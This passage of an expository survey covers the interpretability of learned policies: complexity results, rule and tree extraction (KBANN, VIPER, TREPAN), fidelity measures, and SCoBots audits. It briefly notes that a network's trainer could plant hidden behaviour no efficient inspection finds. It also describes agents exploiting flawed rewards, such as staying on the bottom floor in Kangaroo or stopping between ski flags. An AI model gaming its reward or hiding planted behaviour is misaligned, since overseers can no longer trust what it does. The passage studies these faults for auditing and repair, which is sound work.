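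Suppose a policy decides whether a vehicle brakes, using a list of yes-or-no facts about the road. The four questions are then as follows.

- *Minimum change*: would changing at most $k$ of the facts reverse the decision?
- *Checking a reason*: do these particular facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
- *Shortest reason*: is there a set of at most $k$ facts that guarantees the decision?
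- *Counting*: with some facts fixed, in how many combinations of the others does the vehicle brake?

| | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Shortest reason | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means in polynomial time: the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model and the question. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the evidence, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The same is true of a coNP-complete problem, except that the evidence confirms a "no". A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is thought to stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems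 instantly, and #P-complete problems, which require a count, are thought to be harder still.

The row on checking a reason shows where the difference comes from. In a tree, a program can cross out every branch that contradicts the fixed facts and check whether the remaining leaves agree. A network with 30 facts left open has more than a billion combinations, and in the worst case no known method does much better than searching through them. A single bad combination proves that a reason fails, just as one bridge proved that lane markings did not determine ALVINN's steering, but nothing comparably short proves that a reason holds. Barceló and colleagues show that multilayer networks can represent any logical formula, so a fast method for checking networks would also quickly solve famous problems for which no one has found a fast method in decades.

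The table only partly supports the usual view that decision trees are transparent and networks are not. Finding the shortest reason for a decision is hard even for a tree that a person could trace by hand. Exact counting is hard for perceptrons, though good approximations can be computed quickly for them but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks. Barceló and colleagues say that they study worst cases and explanations of single decisions, and they do not claim to have found the definitive measure of interpretability.

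Later work looks inside the network for small *circuits*, subsets of its units that produce a given behaviour without the rest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the output is NP-complete for one input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the circuit must match on all inputs. In general, the problem stays hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, or if the network is shallow. The paper also shows that finding a short sufficient reason stays hard with only one intermediate layer, as in the pole balancer, though the difficulty appears only with many inputs.

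A program can answer some weaker questions quickly. It can find every unit that responds strongly to all the examples in one set and weakly to all those in another. It can also find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one unit the circuit needs to do so, though the other units may be unnecessary.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example of how many unnecessary components a circuit can contain. Six components each compute something from two yes-or-no inputs, and the network outputs "yes" when an odd number of components output "yes". The result always equals the second input. Components one to five form a circuit that fails if component one is removed, yet component one alone is enough to produce the same result. Components two and four together are also enough, so there is more than one correct answer to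 which part of the network is responsible.

### Does the worst case matter?

A hardness result rules out a fast method that works for every network, but the networks people actually train may be easier, and there are some reasons for hope. Adolfi and colleagues note that their one-input circuit problems can be translated into logic problems that existing programs often solve reasonably well. Hadad and colleagues used verification programs on standard vision networks to find circuits guaranteed to match the network over continuous ranges of inputs. Simon and colleagues expect theory to progress through accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees.

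Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful. They accept that trained networks might have some helpful internal structure, but say the evidence so far is against it, because practical methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not behave like the network. That evidence is as much about current methods as about networks, and better methods may do better. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network could plant a hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

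Checking a rule base can also be hard. When rules have yes-or-no conditions, deciding whether they leave some combination of conditions uncovered is NP-complete. ONCOCIN's programmers could run this missing-rule check routinely because their tables were small. Computational difficulty therefore separates decision trees from networks more clearly than it separates rule bases from networks. Turning the network into a tree first does not help much. Most of the questions in the table could then be answered quickly relative to the size of the tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the network.

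### Rules come with words

Two differences remain after these replies. The smaller one is that rules are easier to correct one at a time. If a specialist changes the dose in ONCOCIN's Rule 80, the change affects patients who meet that rule's conditions. A weight leading into one of the pole balancer's units affects the scores in nearly every situation where that unit is on, which may be half of all situations. Correcting the scores in one region can therefore make them wrong in thousands of others.

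The larger difference is vocabulary. ONCOCIN's rules are written in terms that cancer specialists already used, such as a drug, a treatment cycle or a blood count. Because the terms were familiar, the checker could draft a missing rule in English, just as a driving instructor could object to a column headed "grass". Rewriting a network as a tree produces rules without such terms. In another of Aytekin's examples, a network sorts points into two groups, and the first test in its tree is whether −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 is positive. Experts can do the arithmetic, but they have no opinion about whether a competent agent should use that test.

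ALVINN shows that this problem does not depend on a network's size. If its four intermediate units had used ReLU, they would have had at most 16 on-off patterns, few enough to list, but each condition in the list would still have been a weighted sum of 960 pixels. When Pomerleau looked at such sums as pictures, the word "grass" was his own interpretation.

An auditor of a network has to make this kind of translation before she can compare anything in it with expected knowledge, and the translation can be wrong. Words in a rule base can mislead too, as Clancey found with the age condition in the meningitis rule, but the program still tests exactly what the rule states. A specialist can also find some gaps in a rule base by searching its list of conditions. If no rule in a chemotherapy system mentions kidneys, she knows that the rules never test for them directly. If she finds nothing about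 kidneys in a network, the network may lack the knowledge, or she may have failed to recognise it.

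## Can a trained network be translated into rules?

Aytekin's exact translation of a network into a tree is too long to read for all but the smallest networks, and its conditions have no names. Researchers who want readable rules therefore accept ones that only approximate the network or cover only some situations, and they look for ways to express the conditions in familiar terms.

### Three methods from the 1990s

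*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes KBANN, a system that turns a rule base into a network, trains the network on examples, and turns the trained network back into rules. The extracted rules have names because the process starts with existing rules.

One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The 14 rules taken from the biological literature were so strict that they rejected all 106 example sequences, half of which were promoters. KBANN built a network with a unit for each conclusion in the rules. It put heavy weights on the connections from that conclusion's conditions and light weights on extra connections, which training could strengthen if they turned out to matter.

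After training, a second program works through the network unit by unit. It groups connections with similar weights, gives every connection in a group the same weight, and drops any group that doesn't affect whether the unit switches on. In one example, a unit has four connections with weights of 1.1 and three with weights of 6.1. If it needs a total of 11 to switch on, two heavy connections are enough (12.2), but one heavy connection and all four light ones are not (10.5). The program can therefore drop the light connections and replace the seven weights with a single rule, which applies when at least two of the three remaining conditions hold.

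The method names each extracted rule after its unit and so assumes that training has not changed what the unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik inspected their networks and found that the meanings were usually stable. On new promoter sequences, the difference in accuracy between the extracted rules and the networks was not statistically significant. They concede, however, that there is no way to limit how the rules differ from the network short of copying every unit and connection. Most networks start from random weights, so their units have no names to use for the rules.

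Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, sought rules that provably hold for a network, without having to interpret its individual units. His method, validity-interval analysis, assumes that a rule fails and looks for a contradiction. Suppose a unit computes $4x_1 - x_2$, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and switches on when the total is above 2. To prove that the unit is always on when $x_1$ is at least 0.8, the method assumes that it is off, so the total is at most 2. But the smallest possible total is $3.2 - 1 = 2.2$, which contradicts the assumption. In a network with several layers, the method passes such limits forwards and backwards between layers, tightening them until it finds a contradiction or can tighten them no further.

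Thrun extracted rules from a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The arm was mounted on a table, and a position was safe if the tip stayed above the table. Starting from one safe position, his program widened the range of each joint for as long as it could prove that every position in those ranges was safe. One rule it found was that a position is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third is at 27.3 degrees or less. This rule covers 17.1 percent of all positions, and an engineer could compare it with the arm's geometry.

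The proof shows only that the network classifies these positions as safe. Still, a proven rule in familiar terms is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the black-box claim, although this network predicted positions and did not choose actions.

The method's weakness is that even a large number of rules leaves some positions uncovered. The first ten rules covered 30.2 percent of positions, the first hundred 47.8 percent, and the first ten thousand 84.4 percent. (Thrun writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which does not fit his table.) The remaining positions lie near the curved boundary between safe and unsafe, and no finite number of box-shaped rules can cover them all. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact, accurate rules.

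Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree by querying the network, without examining its weights. The network classifies both existing examples and new ones that TREPAN generates. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because fewer examples reach each branch, but the network can label as many new examples as TREPAN needs. The method works for any model that can be queried, and Craven applied it to a network that had learned to control elevators by reinforcement learning. Unlike Thrun's rules, TREPAN's tree gives an answer for every input, but the match between its answers and the network's is measured on test examples, not proved.

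### How VIPER extracts a tree from a policy

Policies raise a problem that ordinary classifiers do not, because each action affects what the agent sees next. A tree trained only on the network's runs has no examples of how to recover from the tree's mistakes. If it steers slightly too far left, it may reach a part of the road where the network never drove.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this by letting the tree act and asking the network what it would have done. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses two quantities from reinforcement learning. $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect from situation $s$ onwards if the network chooses every action. $Q(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and the network chooses from then on:

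$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = Q(s,\pi(s))$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in situation $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$, and $\pi$ is the network's policy. VIPER gives each situation a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the situations it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network acts.
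2. Label each of these situations with the network's action, and add them to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing situations with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Train a new tree on this set with a standard tree-learning program.

At the end, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best. For the video game Pong, it ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

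Suppose the pole balancer's pole is upright and still, with an expected 150 more points after one push and 149 after the other. The weight is the difference, 1. Now suppose the pole is about to fall to the right. A push to the right saves it and leads to 150 more points, while a push to the left leads to 2. The weight is 148, so VIPER is 148 times as likely to draw this situation for training as the first. A small tree can't copy everything the network does, so the weights make it copy the network where a mistake would lose many points.

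Bastani and colleagues also give an extreme case in which counting agreements with the best policy ranks a worse policy above a better one. An agent stands in a corridor, and the best policy is to walk left and take a turning just before the end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best one everywhere except at the turning, so it earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a reward at the other end nearly as large as the best policy's.

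In practice, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, each a question or an action, to play Pong perfectly. An older method that gave every situation the same weight needed 7,967 nodes.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | Property verified for the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | how far five situations can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never misses the ball, after a repair |
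| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | none |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. The cart-and-pole tree is a single question with two possible actions, although a network for such a task can have hundreds of thousands of linear regions. Most of that detail evidently isn't needed to keep the pole up. The proof for this tree also relies on a linear approximation of the physics.

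The simplified version of Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. Bastani and colleagues turned the tree and the movement of the ball into a set of linear inequalities and had a logic program search for a start from which the paddle would miss. The search found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. They added one question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in this case, repeated the search, and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

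The original network did not have this fault, so an auditor who had read the tree to learn about the network would have reported a problem that wasn't there. The proof about the tree also doesn't show that the network is free of faults, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it has faults of its own.

The Atari tree also differs from its network in its input. The network receives images of the screen, while the tree receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. This makes the tree easier to read, but it can't show how the network finds the ball in an image. It also wouldn't reveal a shortcut in how the network reads images, such as ALVINN's reliance on grass.

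### What fidelity measures

VIPER's published results are scores, and a surrogate can score well while choosing different actions from the network. Fidelity measures the agreement itself. For a surrogate $\hat\pi$, a network $\pi$ and situations drawn from a distribution $D$, it is

$$F_D(\hat\pi,\pi) = \Pr_{s\sim D}\big[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\big]$$

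where the sum counts agreements in $n$ sampled situations.

Fidelity can depend heavily on the choice of $D$. If the imaginary lane-marking tree matches ALVINN on every ordinary stretch of road and never on a bridge, its fidelity is 99.9 percent when one image in a thousand shows a bridge and 50 percent when half of them do. A published fidelity therefore means little without a description of where the situations came from. An audit of the network should use situations the network will face, which may differ from those the surrogate reaches when it acts.

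Even a high figure allows many disagreements over a long run. At 99 percent fidelity, an episode of 1,000 steps has ten expected disagreements. If errors are independent, the chance of none is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. Errors probably aren't independent, since a tree that gets one situation wrong is likely to get similar ones wrong too. At the opposite extreme, the surrogate could match the network throughout 99 episodes and disagree at every step of the hundredth. The fidelity is the same in both cases, but the second surrogate has missed some kind of episode entirely.

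Auditing the surrogate therefore checks the original network only where the two agree, and even there it establishes only which action the network takes. On the training road, the lane-marking tree's steering matched ALVINN's, but the tree would still have given a wrong answer about which features ALVINN used.

Agreement matters most in dangerous situations, but these are often rare, which makes it hardest to test there. If an emergency makes up one situation in 100,000, a test on 10,000 situations has about a one in ten chance of including it. A surrogate that always disagreed with the network in that emergency would lose only 0.001 percentage points of fidelity.

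Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*. An agent crosses a grid of 400 cells to the top right corner, losing one point per step and ten for entering one of a few muddy cells near the middle. Their program summarised the learned policy in two rules: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules describe the agent's behaviour well but leave out the mud. A second stage of their method runs the learned policy, records where the rules would have chosen differently, and extends the rules to cover those cases, which restored the detour around the mud.

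They also extracted ten rules from a network that played a Mario game. Seven of the ten led to a jump, the network's most common action, and an agent following them did not move right often enough to finish the level. After the second stage, the rules scored about as well as the network, but they were longer, and one of the new rules has seven conditions for moving right.

VIPER's weights partly address the problem of rare dangers by making situations count for more when a mistake in them would do more harm. But VIPER can weight only situations that come up in its runs, and it usually gets $Q$ from the network or its training. If a driving network had never been trained on bridges, its estimate of the harm from a wrong turn on one could easily be too low, and VIPER would give the bridge little weight.

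Towell and Shavlik had measured agreement separately for cases where the network was wrong. On the training examples, their rules matched the network 99 percent of the time for promoters and 93 percent for another DNA task. Where the network was wrong, they matched it only 10 and 31 percent of the time. The promoter task has just two possible answers, so whenever the rules disagreed with a mistaken network, they were right. That is welcome in a classifier and unhelpful in an audit, because most of the network's errors would not appear in the rules. (These figures probably rest on few cases, as trained networks make few errors on their own training examples.)

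A surrogate's fidelity to its network can also be a poor guide to how well it plays. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extend SILVER, a method first used on simple control tasks, to two Atari games. They estimate how much each input feature contributes to the network's choices, find situations on the boundary between two actions, label these with the network's actions, and fit a small model to them. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network 82.9 percent of the time but played badly. A decision tree for Road Runner played better than its network but agreed with it only 54.7 percent of the time, so studying the tree would be a reasonable way to learn the game but a poor way to learn about the network.

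Qian and Zhao fit each surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man to only 36 boundary situations, one for each pair of the game's nine actions. Such a fit doesn't ensure that the surrogate matches the trained network in much of the rest of the game.

### Rules for part of a policy

A translation can be partial. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract separate rules from a policy and leave the rest undescribed. They worked with Pac-Man and simulated highway driving, using networks whose inputs were already named features, such as whether there is a wall to the north.

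The researchers ran each trained policy for 600 episodes and searched for conditions that predicted either the action it chose or the action it rated worst. They kept a rule only if it was right at least 90 percent of the time and applied in at least 1 percent of situations. One rule was that Pac-Man avoids going north when there is a wall to the north.

The researchers then used the expectation that turning the maze by 90 degrees should make no difference to good play. Their program, LEGIBLE, turned each rule to face the other three directions, forced the agent to obey all four versions, and checked whether its score rose. The score rose for a version of the wall rule. The policy, a network with two layers of 256 units, had learned to avoid walls in one direction but had not fully learned to do so in the others, where some of the rules it followed applied only under extra conditions. The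 check therefore found an error in the policy and identified both the rule and where the network fails to apply it.

In the six Pac-Man mazes, between 8 and 16 percent of the rule sets raised the score significantly, compared with at most 4 percent of randomly generated ones. A few percent would pass the statistical test by chance, so the difference from the random rules is better evidence than the percentages alone. In three of the five driving tasks, the random rules did better than the turned or mirrored ones. The researchers suggest that their assumptions about symmetry may not have suited those tasks, or that the policies had other kinds of faults.

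Enforcing the best rules together raised the average score in the smallest maze from 1,024 to 1,269. Training the network for twice as long left it at 1,018.

The rules also helped explain a fault the researchers had already noticed. Policies trained with one method, PPO, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into ones they could not eat, while those trained with another, DQN, were more careful. Features describing ghosts appeared about equally often in the rules from both (ratios of 0.78 and 0.82 in the small maze), but features describing whether a ghost could be eaten appeared much less often in the PPO rules (0.21 against 0.60). A Pac-Man player listing what the agent should know would surely have included this distinction.

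Rules like these can help with presence and correctness, but they are not meant to be complete. A rule that passes the 90 percent threshold may still be wrong in one in ten of the situations where it applies. The 1 percent threshold removes rules that seldom apply, so it would probably remove a rule for a rare emergency.

### Running the surrogate instead

The fidelity problem disappears if the network is used only as a teacher. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend VIPER to teams of agents and judge the trees by their performance, because they intend to deploy the trees instead of the networks. A disagreement with the network then matters only if it makes the tree perform worse. An auditor reads the policy that will run and can correct it, as Bastani and colleagues corrected their Pong tree.

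This works well when the tree is small and its questions are about things people have names for. Milani, Zhang and colleagues allow at most six questions between the top of a tree and an action, few enough for a person to follow. Nobody could work through the half-cheetah tree's 9,757 nodes in a reasonable time, and that tree still scored about 4 percent less than its network.

Small trees can also be unreadable if their input features have no clear meaning. In a tree from Qian and Zhao's Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The features are 16 numbers that a network produces by compressing the screen, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that they have no explicit meaning. Replacing the policy with the tree would leave that network in place, so an auditor could follow every test and still not know what the agent was responding to. SCoBots, a family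 of game-playing agents that use VIPER, avoid this problem by first describing the screen in terms of named objects.

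## What have audits of readable policies found, and what do such policies cost?

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues designed SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) to have policies that people could read and correct (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Reading one of these policies revealed a shortcut in Pong, a game researchers had used to test learning agents for about a decade.

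### From objects to a tree

A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps.

1. One program lists the objects on the screen, with each object's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. A second program applies a fixed set of functions to these objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one. People choose the functions beforehand and can add or remove some.
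3. A decision tree tests the resulting numbers and picks an action.

The whole policy is therefore

$$\pi(s) = \rho(\mu(\omega(s)))$$

where $\omega$ finds the objects, $\mu$ computes the relations between them and $\rho$ is the tree. To get the tree, the researchers first train a small network on the relations and then convert it with VIPER. The tree then plays the game in the network's place.

Some of the trees use rules that would make sense to a player. In one situation from a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

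### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. In the situation that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree's action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball, which people would expect a competent agent to track.

This works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The researchers suggest that the agent relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. (Flicker would presumably matter less to this agent than to most, since it got its list of objects from the game's memory.)

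Relying on the paddle is the same kind of shortcut as ALVINN's reliance on grass, but someone found this one by reading the policy, before anything had gone wrong. Reading the policy alone did not show how much the agent depended on the paddle. A tree can use the ball in other branches, and an agent that follows the opponent plays well as long as the opponent follows the ball.

The researchers therefore changed the game. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in another it stops moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was hidden, agents that had scored above the human average in ordinary Pong did no better than agents pressing buttons at random.

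Ordinary deep networks, which learn from screen pixels, failed in the same way, even when trained with a different algorithm. Nobody could have read the shortcut in their weights, but reading the tree had suggested a test that also worked on them. A missing paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might itself confuse a network. The second version of the game helps here because everything stays visible.

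The researchers had also made *saliency maps* of the deep networks, heatmaps that show which parts of an input most affect a network's output. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, so they correctly included the opponent's paddle. But an agent that used all three sensibly would produce much the same map, so a viewer had no reason to suspect a problem.

The researchers repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It could then play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent, and its score in ordinary Pong stayed about the same (17.5, compared with 17.2 before, out of a maximum of 21).

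In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) made a similar repair without retraining. Their Pong policy was a short Python program with six tests, one of which used the height of the opponent's paddle. They replaced that height with the ball's. The edited program did as well as before in the ordinary game, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stood still.

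The readable agents learned the shortcut just as the networks did, because it earned points. Their rules showed the opponent's paddle, so a person could see it and object, but only because somebody had included the opponent among the inputs.

### Faults in the reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving up and for moving in the right direction along each floor. With this reward, the readable agent completed the level every time, which neither the deep networks nor the SCoBots without the extra reward had managed.

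This is a different kind of fault from the one in Pong. The Kangaroo agent was doing what it was rewarded for, and anyone watching it play could have seen that it never went upstairs. Named objects helped more with the repair than with the diagnosis, because whoever wrote the new reward could refer directly to the kangaroo's position and movement.

Such repairs can cause faults of their own. In the skiing game, agents get a large reward at the end for the gates they passed through, which comes so late that it is hard to learn from. When the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the flags, the agent learned to stop between two flags and stay there. They then added a reward for speed, and the score rose to −6,530, fairly close to the human score of −4,336. Without the extra rewards, the readable agent and the deep network had both scored about −23,000, worse than random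 play.

Kohler and colleagues corrected a comparable fault by editing the policy. In Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the points come from shooting enemies. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. That measure doesn't show whether the submarine saves as many divers as it could, and surfacing after every diver might save fewer than collecting several first.

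### Searching for the best small tree

SCoBots and the programs of Kohler and colleagues both start from a trained network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, instead search directly for the tree that earns the most reward. Their method, OMDT, requires a complete description of the task, including every possible situation and the probability of every outcome of every action. Their experiments allow at most three questions before an action, so a tree has at most seven questions and eight leaves.

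The method turns the search into a problem for a standard optimisation program. The main unknown is $x_{s,a}$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with each later step counting less by a factor $\gamma$. The program solves

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}, \qquad 0 \le x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

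Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting there. The first condition requires the agent to leave each situation as often as it starts in it or arrives in it. In the second, $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the tree assigns action $a$ to situation $s$ and 0 otherwise, so the agent can take only the actions that the tree assigns. The limit is never too tight for those actions, because even an agent that stayed in one situation forever would make only $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits. Further conditions ensure that each question compares one feature with one threshold and that each leaf holds one action.

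Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER's trees of the same depth on 13 small tasks. A score of 0 is random play, and 1 is the best possible policy of any size. These are six of the tasks:

| Task | Situations | VIPER | OMDT, two hours | Proved best for its size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 5 × 5 × 5 world | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Exclusive-or puzzle | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
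| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.98 | 1.00 | yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

In the frozen lake task, the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The best policy often goes through the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER used some of its small tree's few leaves to copy what that policy does there. But the tree couldn't reproduce the rest of the route, so the agent never reached that side, and too few leaves were left to avoid the holes on the left, where it went instead.

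OMDT's trees came close to the best possible policy in 8 of the 13 tasks. In the other 5, they scored between 0.43 and 0.70. The search ran out of time in all of these, so the low scores don't show that small trees are inadequate. In tic-tac-toe, for example, VIPER found a better tree of the same depth.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by splitting it into rounds. Each round estimates how good every situation is under the current tree, then finds the best tree for those estimates. The paper applies the method to tasks with up to 7,958 situations. Given an hour each, SPOT did worse than OMDT on four of nine tasks unless it started from a tree that OMDT had found. With that start, it scored 506 percent higher than OMDT on one task, but the increase was only from about 0.0005 to 0.003, on a scale where its scores for other tasks reach 1.

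Xiong and colleagues illustrate a readable policy with a tree for the tiger and the antelope, in which eight rules cover all 625 positions of the two animals on a 5 by 5 grid. For instance, when the antelope is near the left wall, a tiger far to the right closes the horizontal gap first. They describe the tree as recognising two boundaries, the left wall and the top edge. Nothing in the game distinguishes left from right or top from bottom, so a reader can see straight away that the policy is probably missing something. Eight rules may be too few to treat all four sides alike.

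### Programs, logic rules and pruned trees

INTERPRETER, a method from Kohler and colleagues, copies a network into a tree of 16 to 64 nodes and writes the tree out as a Python program. The program can test the difference between two features as well as single features, and these difference tests turned out to be essential in Atari games. One of them can check whether the ball is above the paddle, whereas a tree that tests each height separately needs a long series of tests. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games. They also matched networks that control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed with two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

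Tennis was too hard for a single program of this size, so the researchers trained two programs of 32 nodes, one for each side of the net, and added a test to choose between them. The pair did better than a single program of 64 nodes.

Policies can also be written as logic rules with variables, such as "if any enemy is close, jump". One such rule covers every enemy on the screen, whereas a tree needs separate tests for each. Kohler and colleagues say that NUDGE, an earlier system of this kind, worked only on toy problems in specially made environments.

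Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, apply readable programs to factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs on shared machines as early as possible. Their method, ProRL, writes programs that choose among five rules of thumb common in manufacturing, such as giving priority to the job with the most work remaining. ProRL repeatedly makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant and keeps the best one. Programs can be at most four levels deep.

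The conditions use five named quantities: the balance of load across machines (LD), the share of machines available (AM), the share of operations available (AO), the balance of remaining job times (JD) and the balance of the shortest remaining operation times (ST). One program starts by testing whether

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

Suppose all five quantities are 0.5. The total is 0.235, so the program prioritizes the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.8, the total falls to −0.317, and the program's second condition prioritizes the job with the fewest operations remaining, which is nearly the opposite. A factory manager could do this sum by hand, so the program is simulatable. But she would probably have no view on whether 1.84 is the right weight. ProRL also trains separately for each scheduling problem, so she could have a new program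 to check each time.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with a large decision tree and prune it. Their most successful method counts how often the agent visits each part of the tree, removes the least visited parts, and keeps the change if the average reward stays above a limit. For a simulated lunar lander, it reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to about 30. The average score fell from 90 percent of the original network's score to between 64 and 78 percent, with large variation from one landing to the next.

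Ringer and Tokic check the reward because they recognise that some rarely used branches are crucial. But the check misses any emergency that never comes up in the test runs, so the shorter tree, though easier to read, may lack the rule an expert would look for first.

### Who supplies the vocabulary?

All these methods need someone to provide named inputs. For SCoBots and for Kohler and colleagues' Atari programs, a tool called OCAtari read the positions of objects from the game's memory. A vehicle on a real road has no such memory, so it would need a detector that finds objects in camera images. That detector is usually a neural network, which would need its own audit.

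Delfosse and colleagues tested the effect of detection errors by simulating a detector that missed 5 percent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo, but these policies were the network versions, not the trees.

A vocabulary can also leave out something the agent needs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the list of objects omits the maze walls, although a player needs to know where they are to navigate. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list for Seaquest omits the oxygen level, the agent can't learn to act on it. ONCOCIN's tables had the same weakness.

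Trees depend on the vocabulary more than networks do. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the network versions did worse in only one. A network can compute the distance between two objects, but a tree that compares single numbers with thresholds cannot.

A list that is too long can also slow training. Training a SCoBot on Kangaroo took about 21 hours with every object and relation included, and 6 hours after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant. Choosing what to remove requires knowledge of the game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the ghosts the player can eat from the dangerous ones.

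A program can copy a human policy exactly, using familiar features, and still express it in a way that no person would. Kohler and colleagues took an existing human policy for fertilising maize, which applies fixed amounts (27, 35 and 54) at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Their program chose the same action as this policy every time, a fidelity of 100 percent. An agricultural expert confirmed that it relied on the right features, such as the plants' growth stage. Yet its first test is whether a nitrogen level minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another test subtracts the plants' biomass from the nitrogen level. Someone reading the program would have trouble recovering the three dates that the original policy was based on.

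### Does readability cost performance?

Cynthia Rudin, in the paper quoted earlier for its definition of interpretability, calls the trade-off that many researchers assume between readability and accuracy a myth. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. People can also see what is wrong with a readable model and improve it, as they did in Pong.

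Vos and Verwer's results support her for small tasks. In the seven tasks where the program proved it had found the best tree with three levels of questions, that tree scored at least 0.95. However, these were probably among the easier tasks, since the search could finish.

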